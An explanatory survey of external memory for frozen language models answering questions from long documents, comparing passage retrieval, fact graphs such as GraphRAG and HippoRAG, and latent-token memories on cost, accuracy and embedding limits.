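# External memory for frozen language models answering from long documents: passages, graphs and latent tokens compared

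## What external memory for a frozen model is

External memory for a language model is a store of information outside the model and a procedure that copies a small part of it into the model's input for each question. The model is frozen if its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same while engineers build the memory. The usual task is answering questions about a long text, such as a contract, a novel or a year of chat logs. The system processes the text once and stores the result. For each question, it gives the frozen model, here called the reader, a few passages, facts or vectors instead of the whole text.

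*Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems using the question of which documentary came first, *Life in the Freezer* or *Walking with Cavemen*. The release dates, 1993 and 2003, appear far apart in a long text that is mostly about other things. Answering requires finding both dates and comparing them, which makes this a multi-hop question, one whose answer joins two or more facts. If the memory supplies only one date, the reader has to guess and will be right half the time. A large reader may also have learned both dates in training, so a right answer alone doesn't prove that the memory worked. To check for this, experimenters also run the reader "closed-book", with the question but no document.

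### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Language models take in text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Google estimates that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words for its Gemini models. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for each of its latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000, and Google Cloud's *Long context* gives one million as standard for Gemini. At Google's rate, one million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words, so nearly any single document fits.

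Research on memory mostly uses much smaller readers, which researchers can run and modify themselves. *MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a reader with eight billion weights and a window of 32,768 tokens, and extends the window for longer inputs.

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. Inside a language model, each token has its own input embedding, and the model processes the sequence of these vectors. A separate embedding model can also turn a whole chunk, a short stretch of a document, into a single vector, so that chunks with similar meaning have similar vectors. Search systems use these chunk embeddings to find text relevant to a question. The language model can't use chunk embeddings directly because they belong to a different vector space from its token embeddings, and often have a different length. Fallahpour and colleagues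 therefore train a component that converts chunk embeddings into vectors of the language model's input size. These vectors are latent tokens, which take the place of word tokens in the input but need not correspond to any word.

Each layer of the model then mixes information between tokens by a mechanism called attention. For every token the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value (this "query" has nothing to do with the user's question). To update token i, the layer compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

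a(i, j) = softmax over j of (q(i) · k(j) / √d)

output(i) = Σ over j of a(i, j) v(j)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. Every extra token in the input takes a share of that sum, which is one plausible reason why long inputs cause trouble.

A model writes its answer one token at a time. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of the whole document at each step, the software saves them in a key-value cache. At a hundred thousand tokens, the cache takes up more of the accelerator chip than the model's weights, and every layer rereads all of it at every step, according to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of methods for shrinking what models retain. Providers can keep the cache between questions about the same document, and they charge less for input they can reuse this way. But the cache consists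 of one model's internal vectors, so a different model can't use it.

### Why the model stays frozen

The alternative to external memory is to train the document into the model's weights, which is expensive and has to be repeated when the document changes. With a frozen reader, a new document only adds entries to a store, and deleting a person's records takes no retraining. Some designs train a small memory component. The one by Fallahpour and colleagues has 194 million weights, about a fortieth as many as their reader.

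Another reason to use a frozen model is that the strongest models run on their makers' servers, and customers can't change the weights. Some providers have sold fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) as a service, but OpenAI is winding its platform down and has closed it to new users. Even with full access, training on one body of text can make a model worse at other things, which freezing the model avoids.

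Some systems still need a frozen reader's weights. Zhang and colleagues train the parts of their system that build and search a graph according to how much probability the frozen reader gives to the correct answer. This training works only if the error signal can pass back through the reader, which requires a copy of its weights. A memory that supplies plain text works with any reader, but latent tokens need similar access to the reader even when the system is in use, because commercial interfaces generally accept text and images but not arbitrary vectors.

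### Why a memory helps when the document already fits

The simplest reason to use external memory is price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a rate of $8 per million input tokens, so a 200,000-token document costs $1.60 per question, while a thousand tokens of well-chosen passages cost less than a cent. Reusing the key-value cache narrows this gap. Cache reads cost $0.20 per million tokens, so the whole document costs four cents, about five times the price of the passages instead of two hundred times. The price argument is therefore weak for a document that many people query in quick succession, but much stronger for an archive that someone consults once a month, since providers don't hold a cache for long. Some models also charge more for long prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* sets the rate for prompts above 272,000 input tokens at double the normal one.

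External memory can also make answers faster. Fallahpour and colleagues measured 0.74 seconds per answer with their memory and 19.9 seconds with the full text in the prompt, using 512 documents and a single H100 data-centre chip. They add that the gain is mainly for large collections, because with small ones generating the answer takes most of the time.

The reason for using an external memory that researchers argue about most is accuracy. Independent tests suggest that a model's accuracy on long inputs depends on the kind of question. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and Gouk, 2026) separated input length from three other sources of difficulty: how much evidence a question needs, how widely that evidence is scattered, and how many dependent steps lead from it to the answer. As inputs grew, accuracy held up fairly well when the evidence was in one place and fell sharply when it was dispersed.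 Google Cloud advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" across Gemini's million-token window, and if that held for every kind of question, a memory could only save money and time. Both findings can be true, because a current model can find one planted fact in a very long text and still do badly on a question like the one about the documentaries.

Two other papers report similar results. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests models such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the easier versions of its tasks, but the performance of all of them dropped steeply on the harder ones. *LEAPS* (2026) compares 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Performance got worse with length on two skills, keeping track of a changing state and learning a pattern from the input. The newest models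 in that comparison were from the generation of GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and later models may do better.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports results for 26 models answering questions about documents at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every model was less accurate at the greater length. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, lost 28 percentage points. When asked about things absent from the documents, it made up answers 54% of the time at the greater length, up from 42% at the shorter. The loss varied widely between models, so Llama's figure doesn't show how much a current frontier model would lose.

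Accuracy also depends on where the supporting sentence lies. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, and two ordinary language models were all least accurate when that sentence was near the middle of the input. Jev's accuracy also fell from 93.5% on LongBench items of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on items of around 20,000, but these were different items and the longer ones may be harder. Anthropic calls the general loss of accuracy with longer inputs "context rot" and says that it appears in all models, more gently in some than in others.

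A good memory would put the two release dates next to each other in a short input, making the question easy for the reader. The memory then has to do the hard part, which is extracting both dates from the long text.

### Writing and reading

Every design discussed here fits three steps:

M = Write(document)

m = Read(M, question)

answer = Reader(m, question)

The write step turns the document into a store M once. For each question, the read step takes an extract m from M, and the reader receives only m and the question. The number of memory tokens in m is the reader budget, which need not grow with M. In the system of Fallahpour and colleagues, M grows by one embedding with each new chunk, while m stays at 16 latent tokens. At the two extremes are the full-context baseline, where m is the entire document, and the closed-book baseline, where m is empty.

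Designs differ in what M holds (the original text, facts extracted from it, or vectors) and in whether m consists of words or of latent tokens, which only a model can interpret. A person can see that the 1993 date is missing by reading a passage or a list of facts, but not by looking at sixteen vectors.

The remaining choice is whether the system decides what to keep before or after the question arrives. Colaco and Lahjouji treat this as decisive. They describe every method for shrinking memory as a search for a representation that fits in B bits and loses as little accuracy as possible on the task. A method that must choose before the question arrives has to divide those bits among everything somebody might ask. They put the penalty for this at H(Q), the entropy of the question, which is the average number of bits needed to identify the question asked.

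That penalty looks too small. Suppose a document contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, and the question asks for one of them at random. Specifying which fact takes about 10 bits. A memory written after the question needs only one bit, for the answer. By the survey's formula, a memory written before the question should need about 11 bits, but it needs all 1,000 to answer every possible question without error. The gap is smaller for real documents, since facts overlap and a designer can often predict what people will ask. Still, a memory written before the question can need far more bits than the formula suggests.

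One way around the problem is to keep everything and select later, which Colaco and Lahjouji call reversibility. Passage retrieval does this with the original text, but a graph of facts does so only in part. If the release year of *Life in the Freezer* was not extracted when the graph was built, no later search of the graph will find it.

| Design | What the store holds | When the system chooses the content | What the reader gets |
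| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage retrieval | Original text, plus an embedding of each chunk | After the question | Text |
| Graph memory | Facts as subject, relation and object | Extraction before the question, selection after it | Text |
| Question-independent latent tokens | A small set of learned vectors | Before the question | Vectors |
| Question-conditioned latent tokens | An embedding of each chunk | After the question, within what the embeddings preserve | Vectors |
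| Graph stored as vectors | Facts, plus a learned vector for each | Extraction before the question, selection after it | Text |

### Tests and scores

A handful of tests recur in the published comparisons:

- HotpotQA has questions that join facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- WikiHop also requires steps across several documents, and the system picks its answer from a list of candidates.
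- NarrativeQA asks about the plots of books and films.
- TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with pages that contain the answer. The question writers worked independently of those pages, so the wording often differs.
- FactKG asks whether a claim is true or false, given facts from a knowledge graph.
- LongMemEval asks an assistant about things a user told it over many past chat sessions.
- LongBench is a collection of long-input tasks, including question answering and summarisation.

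The name of a test is a poor guide to the length of its inputs. In the versions that Zhang and colleagues prepared, inputs averaged 965 tokens for NarrativeQA, 1,310 for HotpotQA and 1,807 for WikiHop, short enough to fit many times over in any current model's context window. Their TriviaQA documents, which they used only for training, averaged 18,828 tokens.

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, but the rule for what counts as correct varies. In two of their personalisation tests, Fallahpour and colleagues embed the reader's answer as a vector and count it as correct if the nearest of the listed options is the correct one. Exact match is stricter and requires the same words as the reference answer, usually after the scorer removes differences such as capitalisation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's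 words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). ROUGE-L is calculated the same way, but counts only the words in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Partial credit for matching words can make a wrong answer look partly right. If the reference is "Life in the Freezer came first" and the reader answers "Walking with Cavemen came first", two words match, out of five in the answer and six in the reference, so F1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.36.

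## Retrieving passages of the original text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) stores the whole text and selects from it when a question arrives. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name in 2020, and RAG is still the most common way to give a frozen model outside knowledge.

### From document to prompt

The benchmark by Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, uses a typical pipeline. The software cuts the text into chunks of about 256 tokens. An embedding model, in this case OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, turns each chunk into a vector, and the system saves the vector beside the chunk's text. That completes the write step. When a question comes in, the same model embeds it, and the system scores every chunk by how close its vector lies to the question's vector. The ten best chunks go into the prompt together with the question. In symbols:

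s(q, i) = E(q) · x(i)

R(q) = the k chunks with the largest s(q, i)

answer = Reader(text of R(q), q)

E(q) is the embedding of the question and x(i) is the embedding of chunk i. Most embedding models produce vectors of length one, so s is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With k = 10, the reader budget is about 2,560 tokens however long the document is.

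Han and colleagues also tested adding a reranking step. The system shortlists 20 chunks instead of ten, then runs a second model, a cross-encoder, on each one. The cross-encoder reads the question and the chunk together, so it can judge whether the chunk answers the question, whereas an embedding model has to produce the chunk's vector before any question exists. The cross-encoder needs a full run for every pair, so the system uses it only on the shortlist.

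Take the question of which documentary came first, and suppose the best four chunks get these (invented) scores:

| Chunk | What it contains | Similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | *Life in the Freezer* came out in 1993 | 0.81 |
| 15 | How the crew of *Life in the Freezer* worked in the cold | 0.74 |
| 340 | *Walking with Cavemen* came out in 2003 | 0.72 |
| 97 | A history of nature documentaries | 0.58 |

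At k = 1 the reader gets only 1993, one of the two dates. Raising k to 2 doesn't help, because chunk 15 is about the same series but has no date. At k = 3 the reader has both dates, in 768 tokens. A good reranker might have moved chunk 340 up to second place, since it contains a title and a year.

Chunk size matters too. A model usually embeds a chunk by merging the vectors of all its tokens into one, which is called pooling. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves that the more the sentences in a text differ in meaning, the further the merged vector moves from each of them. It also finds that changes of topic, more than length itself, make the embeddings of long texts bunch together. These results favor small chunks, but small chunks can lose context. If a chunk contains "It came out in 2003" and the name of the series is in the chunk before, nothing in the vector connects the date to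 a question about the series. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts this loss of context among RAG's main weaknesses, and it is one reason to build graphs instead.

### What keeping the text buys

Retrieved passages give the language model the document's exact wording. This can decide the answer to a question about a contract, because a summary that shortens "not less than 30 days" to "30 days" changes the meaning.

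Users can also check the answer against its source. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes RAG as giving "provenance by construction", since the retrieved passages are themselves the evidence. The same paper distinguishes whether the evidence was in the prompt from whether the model used it, and a list of passages only shows whether it was in the prompt.

Indexing is cheap because it takes one pass with a small model. The embedding model in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) costs $0.02 per million tokens, so indexing a 250,000-token document has a one-time cost of half a cent.

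Any language model can serve as the reader. Han and colleagues saved the passages that each method retrieved, then ran the answering step separately with Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### Where similarity search fails

All of this depends on the right passage having a vector near the question's, and often it doesn't. *MemoRAG* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the relationships between a book's main characters. No single passage resembles that question. The evidence is in hundreds of scenes, most of which don't contain a word like "relationship".

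Multi-hop questions are harder for a different reason, since one search may not find every fact needed. The documentary question is a mild case because it includes the titles of both series, so one search can find both dates. But suppose someone asks where the composer of *Walking with Cavemen* was born. The passage with the birthplace contains the composer's name but not the series title, so it looks nothing like the question. The system has to find the name and then search again with it. On FactKG, Fallahpour and colleagues found that accuracy with 50 retrieved chunks was 78.7% on claims that rest on one fact and 51.8% on claims that combine four.

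Search also gets worse as the store grows, even if the new material is irrelevant, because any added chunk may happen to outscore the right one. S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, mixed a million web passages into SciFact, a much smaller test of scientific search. Recall@10, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten, fell by roughly 20%. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) reports the same problem in a working system with 1,128 documents on road building and transport. Traffic and crash reports make up 1.9% of the documents but 34.8% of the chunks, so they crowd the results. Restricting each search to one subject area excludes between 65% and 98.5% of the chunks. The problem is smaller for a single long document, because even a million tokens make only about 3,900 chunks.

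### What a single vector can hold

In 2025 a group at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University argued that some of these failures are built into the method. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a store of n documents and questions that each have k relevant ones. To handle every question anybody could ask, the system needs, for every possible set of k documents, some question vector that ranks exactly those k on top. They also require a safety margin. The lowest score inside the set must beat the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. If d is the number of dimensions, meaning the length of the vectors, they prove that

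C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is short. Two question vectors that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ drawn around all the question vectors don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing the volumes limits how many there can be.

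The bound depends mostly on k. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, it is 12 dimensions for k = 2, 52 for k = 10, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. The embedding models that Weller and colleagues tested have 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. So the theorem matters for real systems only when a question has hundreds or thousands of relevant passages and any combination of that many passages might be the right one. For retrieving ten chunks from one long document, the bound is around 30 dimensions, far fewer than ordinary models have.

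The theorem gives only a minimum, though, and the number of dimensions actually needed can be higher. To estimate it, Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text, until every pair of documents could be the top two results for some query. With 100 documents this took more than 18 dimensions, against a theoretical minimum of 4. Extrapolating far beyond these small experiments, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for up to about 4 million documents, and 4,096 for about 250 million.

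The LIMIT test has 50,000 short profiles of people ("Jon likes quokkas and apples", with a longer list of likes) and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?". Each question has exactly two right profiles, and together the questions cover nearly every possible pair among 46 of the profiles. The task is trivial for a person with a search box, but the best embedding models of the time struggled to get 20% of the right profiles into their top 100. With only those 46 profiles in the store, no embedding model got 60% of the right profiles into its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt.

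The test doesn't confirm the theorem, because the numbers don't fit. S and colleagues point out that if each question has at most k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to rank them correctly, which makes five for LIMIT. That result doesn't account for the margin, and the slightest noise breaks a ranking with almost no margin. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the best achievable margin, about 1/(2√k), needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) for a store of n documents, so the number grows only logarithmically with the size of the store. Weller and colleagues themselves fitted the 46-profile version into 12 dimensions, and they concede that real models must have other weaknesses.

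The problem is more likely in the step that embeds the question. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and, for each question in 20 datasets, computed a question vector that ranks the right documents as high as possible. This requires knowing the right documents in advance, so it gives an upper limit on recall rather than a usable retrieval method. The limit was above 95% on nearly all the datasets, even with a small embedding model. The question vectors that models produced rarely got past 50% recall and often stayed under 25%. Further training mostly improved results on the training questions. On BRIGHT, a test in which relevant documents share few words with the question, two fine-tuned models reached 96% and 98% on questions they had trained on, but 15% and 25% on new ones.

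With thousands of dimensions and a handful of right answers, a suitable question vector nearly always exists, but a model may not be able to produce it. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task in which a perfect question encoder exists but a broad class of training methods would take exponentially long to find it. Searches with short vectors can fail because the vectors have too few dimensions. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), on product search with embeddings of at most 384 dimensions, attributes 40.2% of 500 failed searches to a lack of dimensions. For document question answering with ordinary models, the evidence points to the model placing the question's vector badly.

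### Better ways to search

The oldest remedy is to add keyword search. The standard method, BM25, scores a chunk by which of the question's words it contains, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the chunk's length. BM25 scores almost perfectly on LIMIT, and it would easily find chunk 340 because "Cavemen" is a rare word. It does worse when the text and the question use different words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the likes in the 46 profiles with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while that of one of the strongest embedding models fell by 38.9%. Since the two methods fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the lists, for instance by scoring each chunk 1/(60 + its rank) in each list and adding the two scores.

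A costlier remedy is to store one vector per token. The score of a chunk is then

s(q, i) = Σ over question tokens t of max over chunk tokens u of (q(t) · x(i, u))

so each word of the question looks for its own best match. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, S and colleagues got 98% recall@10 this way and about 40% with single vectors. Weller and colleagues had seen almost no gain from similar training of a single-vector model (2.8% at best), and the two groups don't agree on why. Training a single-vector model on LIMIT also damaged it elsewhere, with recall on ordinary web search dropping by more than 40%, against about 1% for the multi-vector model. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) adds a proof that for some patterns of relevance, single vectors need exponentially many dimensions where sets of vectors don't. Since 2k + 1 dimensions always suffice, those must be patterns in which a question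 has an enormous number of relevant documents. The drawback of multi-vector search is the size of the index, which holds up to 256 vectors for a 256-token chunk, though compression reduces this a good deal.

Another approach is to change the question instead of the index. A language model can split the documentary question into "When did *Life in the Freezer* come out?" and "When did *Walking with Cavemen* come out?", so that each search only has to get its first result right. In a method named HyDE, a model invents a passage that might answer the question, and the system searches with that passage, on the theory that a fake answer looks more like the real passage than the question does. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, these methods helped only a little. A rewriting method averaged 30.1 over 13 datasets, compared with 29.7 for the best plain search. The rewriting model hasn't seen the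 document, so it can only guess at its wording.

Repeated search can find the composer's birthplace. The model reads the passages from one search, writes a step of reasoning, and uses that step as the next search. Han and colleagues found that repeated search and reranking helped on both tests where they tried them, and helped more on multi-hop questions. But an early mistake misdirects the later searches, a criticism *LongR* (2026) makes of search agents in general.

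MemoRAG, the system that Qian and colleagues built, tries to fix the rewriting problem by letting a model see the document before it guesses. It adds a memory model to the pipeline:

clue = Memory(question)

E = the chunks that best match the clue

answer = Reader(E, question)

The memory model reads the whole document once. After every stretch of text it writes a few memory tokens, keeps their keys and values, and discards those of the ordinary tokens. The compression ratio ranges from 4 to 64, and at 64 a model with a 128,000-token window can cover 8 million tokens. When a question arrives, the memory model drafts an answer from this compressed record, and the system uses the draft to search the original text. For the documentaries, the draft might read "*Life in the Freezer* came out in 1993, *Walking with Cavemen* in 2001". The second year is wrong, but the sentence resembles chunk 340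 closely enough for the search to find it, and the reader takes the date from there. The best feature of the design seems to me to be that mistakes in the lossy memory may waste a search but don't go straight into the answer.

Qian and colleagues train the memory model in three stages. They first train only the new weights that write the memory tokens, then train the model on example clues that stronger models drafted and people corrected, and finally train it to prefer whichever of two clues led to the better final answer. Over the 13 datasets MemoRAG averaged 40.2, against 35.0 for the full context and 29.7 for plain retrieval. On HotpotQA the three scores were 54.8, 48.1 and 42.1. The reader was Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, so the win over full context is weak evidence about stronger readers. The win over plain retrieval is more convincing, since both methods gave their passages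 to the same reader. MemoRAG takes longer than plain retrieval, both to index the document and to answer, because the memory model must read the whole document once and then write a clue for each question.

### Retrieval or the whole document

Retrieval costs much less than giving the model the whole document. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, full context took about 247,754 input tokens and cost $0.118 per question, averaged over a larger and a smaller model. Keyword search and vector search each sent about 8,500 tokens and cost less than half a cent, so full context cost about 26 times as much, before any savings from reusing a cache.

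The accuracy results conflict. Full context beat plain retrieval in the MemoRAG tests, where the reader could take in 128,000 tokens. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, Fallahpour and colleagues found that 50 retrieved chunks beat the full context on 15 of 21 metrics. Qwen3-8B's context window had to be extended to hold the longer inputs, which may have hurt its performance. *LongR* reports a near tie on LongBench v2, a harder set of four-option questions about long documents. Adding simple retrieval raised Qwen3-8B's score from 32.99% to 34.59%, while guessing would score 25%.

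Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how well readers handle long inputs. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier studies and notes that most open models did best with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of retrieved text and then got worse, while GPT-4o kept improving up to 128,000. As readers get better at handling long inputs, the balance should shift towards full context. None of these accuracy tests used a current frontier model, so how far it has shifted is unknown.

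The better method also depends on the question. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), a review, concludes that full context does better when the evidence is spread evenly and retrieval does better when it is sparse, provided the search finds it. This is compatible with the finding by Qin and colleagues that accuracy on long inputs drops sharply when evidence is dispersed. A model given the whole text does badly on dispersed evidence, but a model given only ten passages does worse because it never sees most of the evidence.

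*Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) tested a model on 295 questions about ten film scripts from NarrativeQA. With the full script in the prompt, the model answered 52.9% correctly, using roughly 41,000 tokens per question. Chunk retrieval did poorly, which the paper attributes to it returning only a few passages, usually leaving out parts of the film that the question depends on. But the paper's own index beat the full script with about 4,000 tokens per question, so a short prompt can be enough if a better method than chunk similarity selects its contents.

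Retrieval is better when an archive is too large for any context window, when the model handles long inputs badly, or when the answer sits in one or two places and is worded like the question. Full context is better when the document fits and the question is about the whole of it, such as why a character changes her mind. It also suits a contract where a clause on page 3 alters one on page 90. More elaborate retrieval doesn't necessarily change this. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, controlled comparisons found that a well-tuned single search can match complicated pipelines when both can send the model the same number of tokens.

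The right choice depends on the question, so some systems choose separately for each one. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes schemes that try the retrieved passages first and send the whole document only if those aren't enough, which can approach full-context quality with much less computation. This works for the documentaries, because a reader with only one date can tell that the other is missing. It is riskier for a question like how many times a character lies, because if the passages contain only three of eight lies, nothing in the prompt shows that five are missing.

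## Extracting a graph of facts

A graph memory connects facts before a question arrives, whereas passage retrieval splits and indexes the text but leaves connecting the facts until then. A language model reads the document once and writes out the facts it finds, and software links facts that mention the same person or thing. If page 3 names the composer of *Walking with Cavemen* and page 400 gives the composer's birthplace, the graph links the two facts through the composer. The birthplace, which similarity search tends to miss, is then two steps from the title.

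The other argument for a graph is that people can read it. Someone who doubts an answer can look up *Life in the Freezer*, see every fact stored about it, and correct a missing or wrong year by hand. To check the original text, they would have to find every mention. But published comparisons measure accuracy and cost, so it is unclear how often anyone uses a graph this way.

### From sentences to triples

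A triple stores one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The subjects and objects become the nodes of the graph, and the relations become edges, the links between nodes. For the two documentaries, a model might write these triples (with the composer's real name, and invented chunk numbers):

| Chunk | Subject | Relation | Object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | *Life in the Freezer* | came out in | 1993 |
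| 340 | *Walking with Cavemen* | came out in | 2003 |
| 341 | *Walking with Cavemen* | has music by | the composer |
| 702 | the composer | comes from | the home town |

*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model twice for each passage. The first prompt asks for the named entities, such as people, places and titles. The second gives the model the passage and that list, and asks for triples. The list steers the model towards names but still allows other noun phrases as subjects and objects. There is no fixed set of relations, so the model can write "came out in" for one series and "first aired on" for another. The method extracted 107,448 distinct triples from the 11,656 passages of MuSiQue, a test of multi-hop questions, about nine per passage.

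The model misses many facts during extraction. Han and colleagues built graphs with GPT-4o-mini and found that the graphs contained only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5% of those for Natural Questions, a set of real questions from web users. A reader that sees only triples therefore can't find the answer to about a third of the questions, however good the search is. A stronger extractor may help. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised accuracy on MultiHop-RAG, a test on news articles, from 71.2% to 75.1% with a 70-billion-parameter reader, but didn't improve it with an 8-billion-parameter reader.

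### Merging names

The extractor works on one passage at a time, so the same thing can enter the graph under several names. If chunk 341 contains the composer's full name and chunk 702 only the surname, the graph has two nodes for the composer with no link between them, and the path to the home town is broken.

*TERAG* (Xiao, Tsang and Bai, 2025) merges two nodes only if their types and names are identical, so a person's full name and surname remain separate nodes. It can also merge different people with the same name, such as the film composer and the classical guitarist John Williams. HippoRAG keeps the nodes separate and adds a "synonym" edge between any two whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. On MuSiQue, with one of its two embedding models, this produced 191,636 synonym edges, many more than there were triples. A search through the graph therefore often follows guesses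 about which names mean the same thing. Two documentaries with similar titles, for example, could easily be linked as synonyms.

### Summaries of communities

Microsoft researchers introduced GraphRAG in 2024 for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. Such a question doesn't resemble any passage and can't be answered by a single triple. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 12 graph-based methods, including two versions of GraphRAG, from a common set of parts, which makes the steps easy to compare.

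GraphRAG's extractor writes a name and a short description for each entity and relation. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of entities with many links to each other and few to the rest. It does this at several levels, with small communities inside larger ones. A language model then writes a report on each community.

The system can search the result in two ways. In global search, the model goes through all the community reports down to a chosen level, writes a partial answer from each, and scores how useful that answer is. It then writes a final answer from the highest-scoring ones. Local search, which is for questions about particular things, finds the entities whose embeddings are closest to the question's and collects their relations, the chunks where linked entities appear together, and the reports on their communities.

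Global search has to process a large part of the collection for every question. Zhou and colleagues tested it on broad questions about 1.4 million tokens of text. It used 353,889 tokens and took 521 seconds per question, compared with 1,680 tokens and 9 seconds for plain retrieval. They then tried a variant that runs the model only on the most relevant reports, picked by vector search, and some original chunks. It used 3,784 tokens per question, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred its answers to GraphRAG's. Global search evidently used most of its tokens on reports barely relevant to the question.

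### Two searches at once

LightRAG, also from 2024, uses two vector searches instead of communities. A language model first extracts two lists of keywords from the question. The system searches for entities using the "low-level" list of specific names, and for relations, which have their own descriptions and keywords, using the "high-level" list of broader topics. It then adds the relations attached to the entities it found, and the chunks they came from.

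For the composer question, the low-level list would contain *Walking with Cavemen*. The search would find that node and its relations, including the one linking it to the composer. The home town is one step further, so the high-level search has to find the relation between composer and town, using a keyword like "birthplace". The document may also give birthplaces for many other people, so the right one may not rank near the top.

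### A random walk from the question

HippoRAG avoids this problem by following links for more than one step. It uses personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. The original algorithm ranks each page by how often a walker following links at random forever would land on it. In the personalized version, the walker keeps jumping back to a chosen starting point. Each node's score is the long-run probability of finding the walker there (*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, 2025), so nodes close to the start score highest.

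In symbols, for a graph with two-way links:

p(j) = (1 − d) s(j) + d Σ over neighbours i of j of p(i) / deg(i)

Here p(j) is the share of time the walker spends at node j, deg(i) is the number of links at node i, and s(j) is the probability of starting at j. HippoRAG uses a language model to extract the names from the question, then matches each name to the node with the most similar embedding. These nodes share the starting probability equally. The chance that the walker continues instead of jumping back to a starting node is d, which HippoRAG sets to 0.5.

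Take the part of the graph around *Walking with Cavemen*, with four nodes and three links:

2003 — *Walking with Cavemen* — the composer — the home town

The question contains only the title, so s is 1 for that node and 0 for the others. Writing W, Y, C and T for the title, the year, the composer and the town, the formula gives

p(W) = 0.5 + 0.5 (p(Y) + p(C)/2)

p(Y) = 0.5 · p(W)/2

p(C) = 0.5 (p(W)/2 + p(T))

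p(T) = 0.5 · p(C)/2

The solution is p(W) = 0.622, p(C) = 0.178, p(Y) = 0.156 and p(T) = 0.044. The town gets a positive score although the question contains neither its name nor the composer's.

HippoRAG then scores each passage by summing the scores of its nodes, counting each node as many times as it appears in the passage. Chunk 341, with the title and the composer, scores 0.800; chunk 340, with the title and the year, 0.778; and chunk 702, with the composer and the town, 0.222. Chunks with none of the four nodes score zero. The birthplace passage, chunk 702, therefore ranks third in the whole document after one search. The reader receives the original text of these passages, and the triples are used only to find them.

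The walk ignores the labels on the links and treats them all as plain associations, so a "comes from" link passes on the same probability as a "once visited" link. One refinement divides each node's starting weight by the number of passages it appears in, which gives rare names more influence than common ones.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that this method can also handle questions that repeated search fails on. Their example is finding a Stanford professor who does Alzheimer's research when no passage mentions both facts. Repeated search would have to start by going through thousands of Stanford professors or Alzheimer's researchers. A walk that starts from both "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's" gives extra probability to any node linked to both.

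On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop test, HippoRAG found 89.1% of the relevant passages in its top five results, against 68.2% for ColBERTv2, a search model with one vector per token. HippoRAG led by less on MuSiQue, with 51.9% against 49.2%, and was slightly behind on HotpotQA. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute part of the large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA to the test's design, because its questions center on named entities. HippoRAG's searches cost at most a tenth as much as repeated search with a language model and were 6 to 13 times faster.

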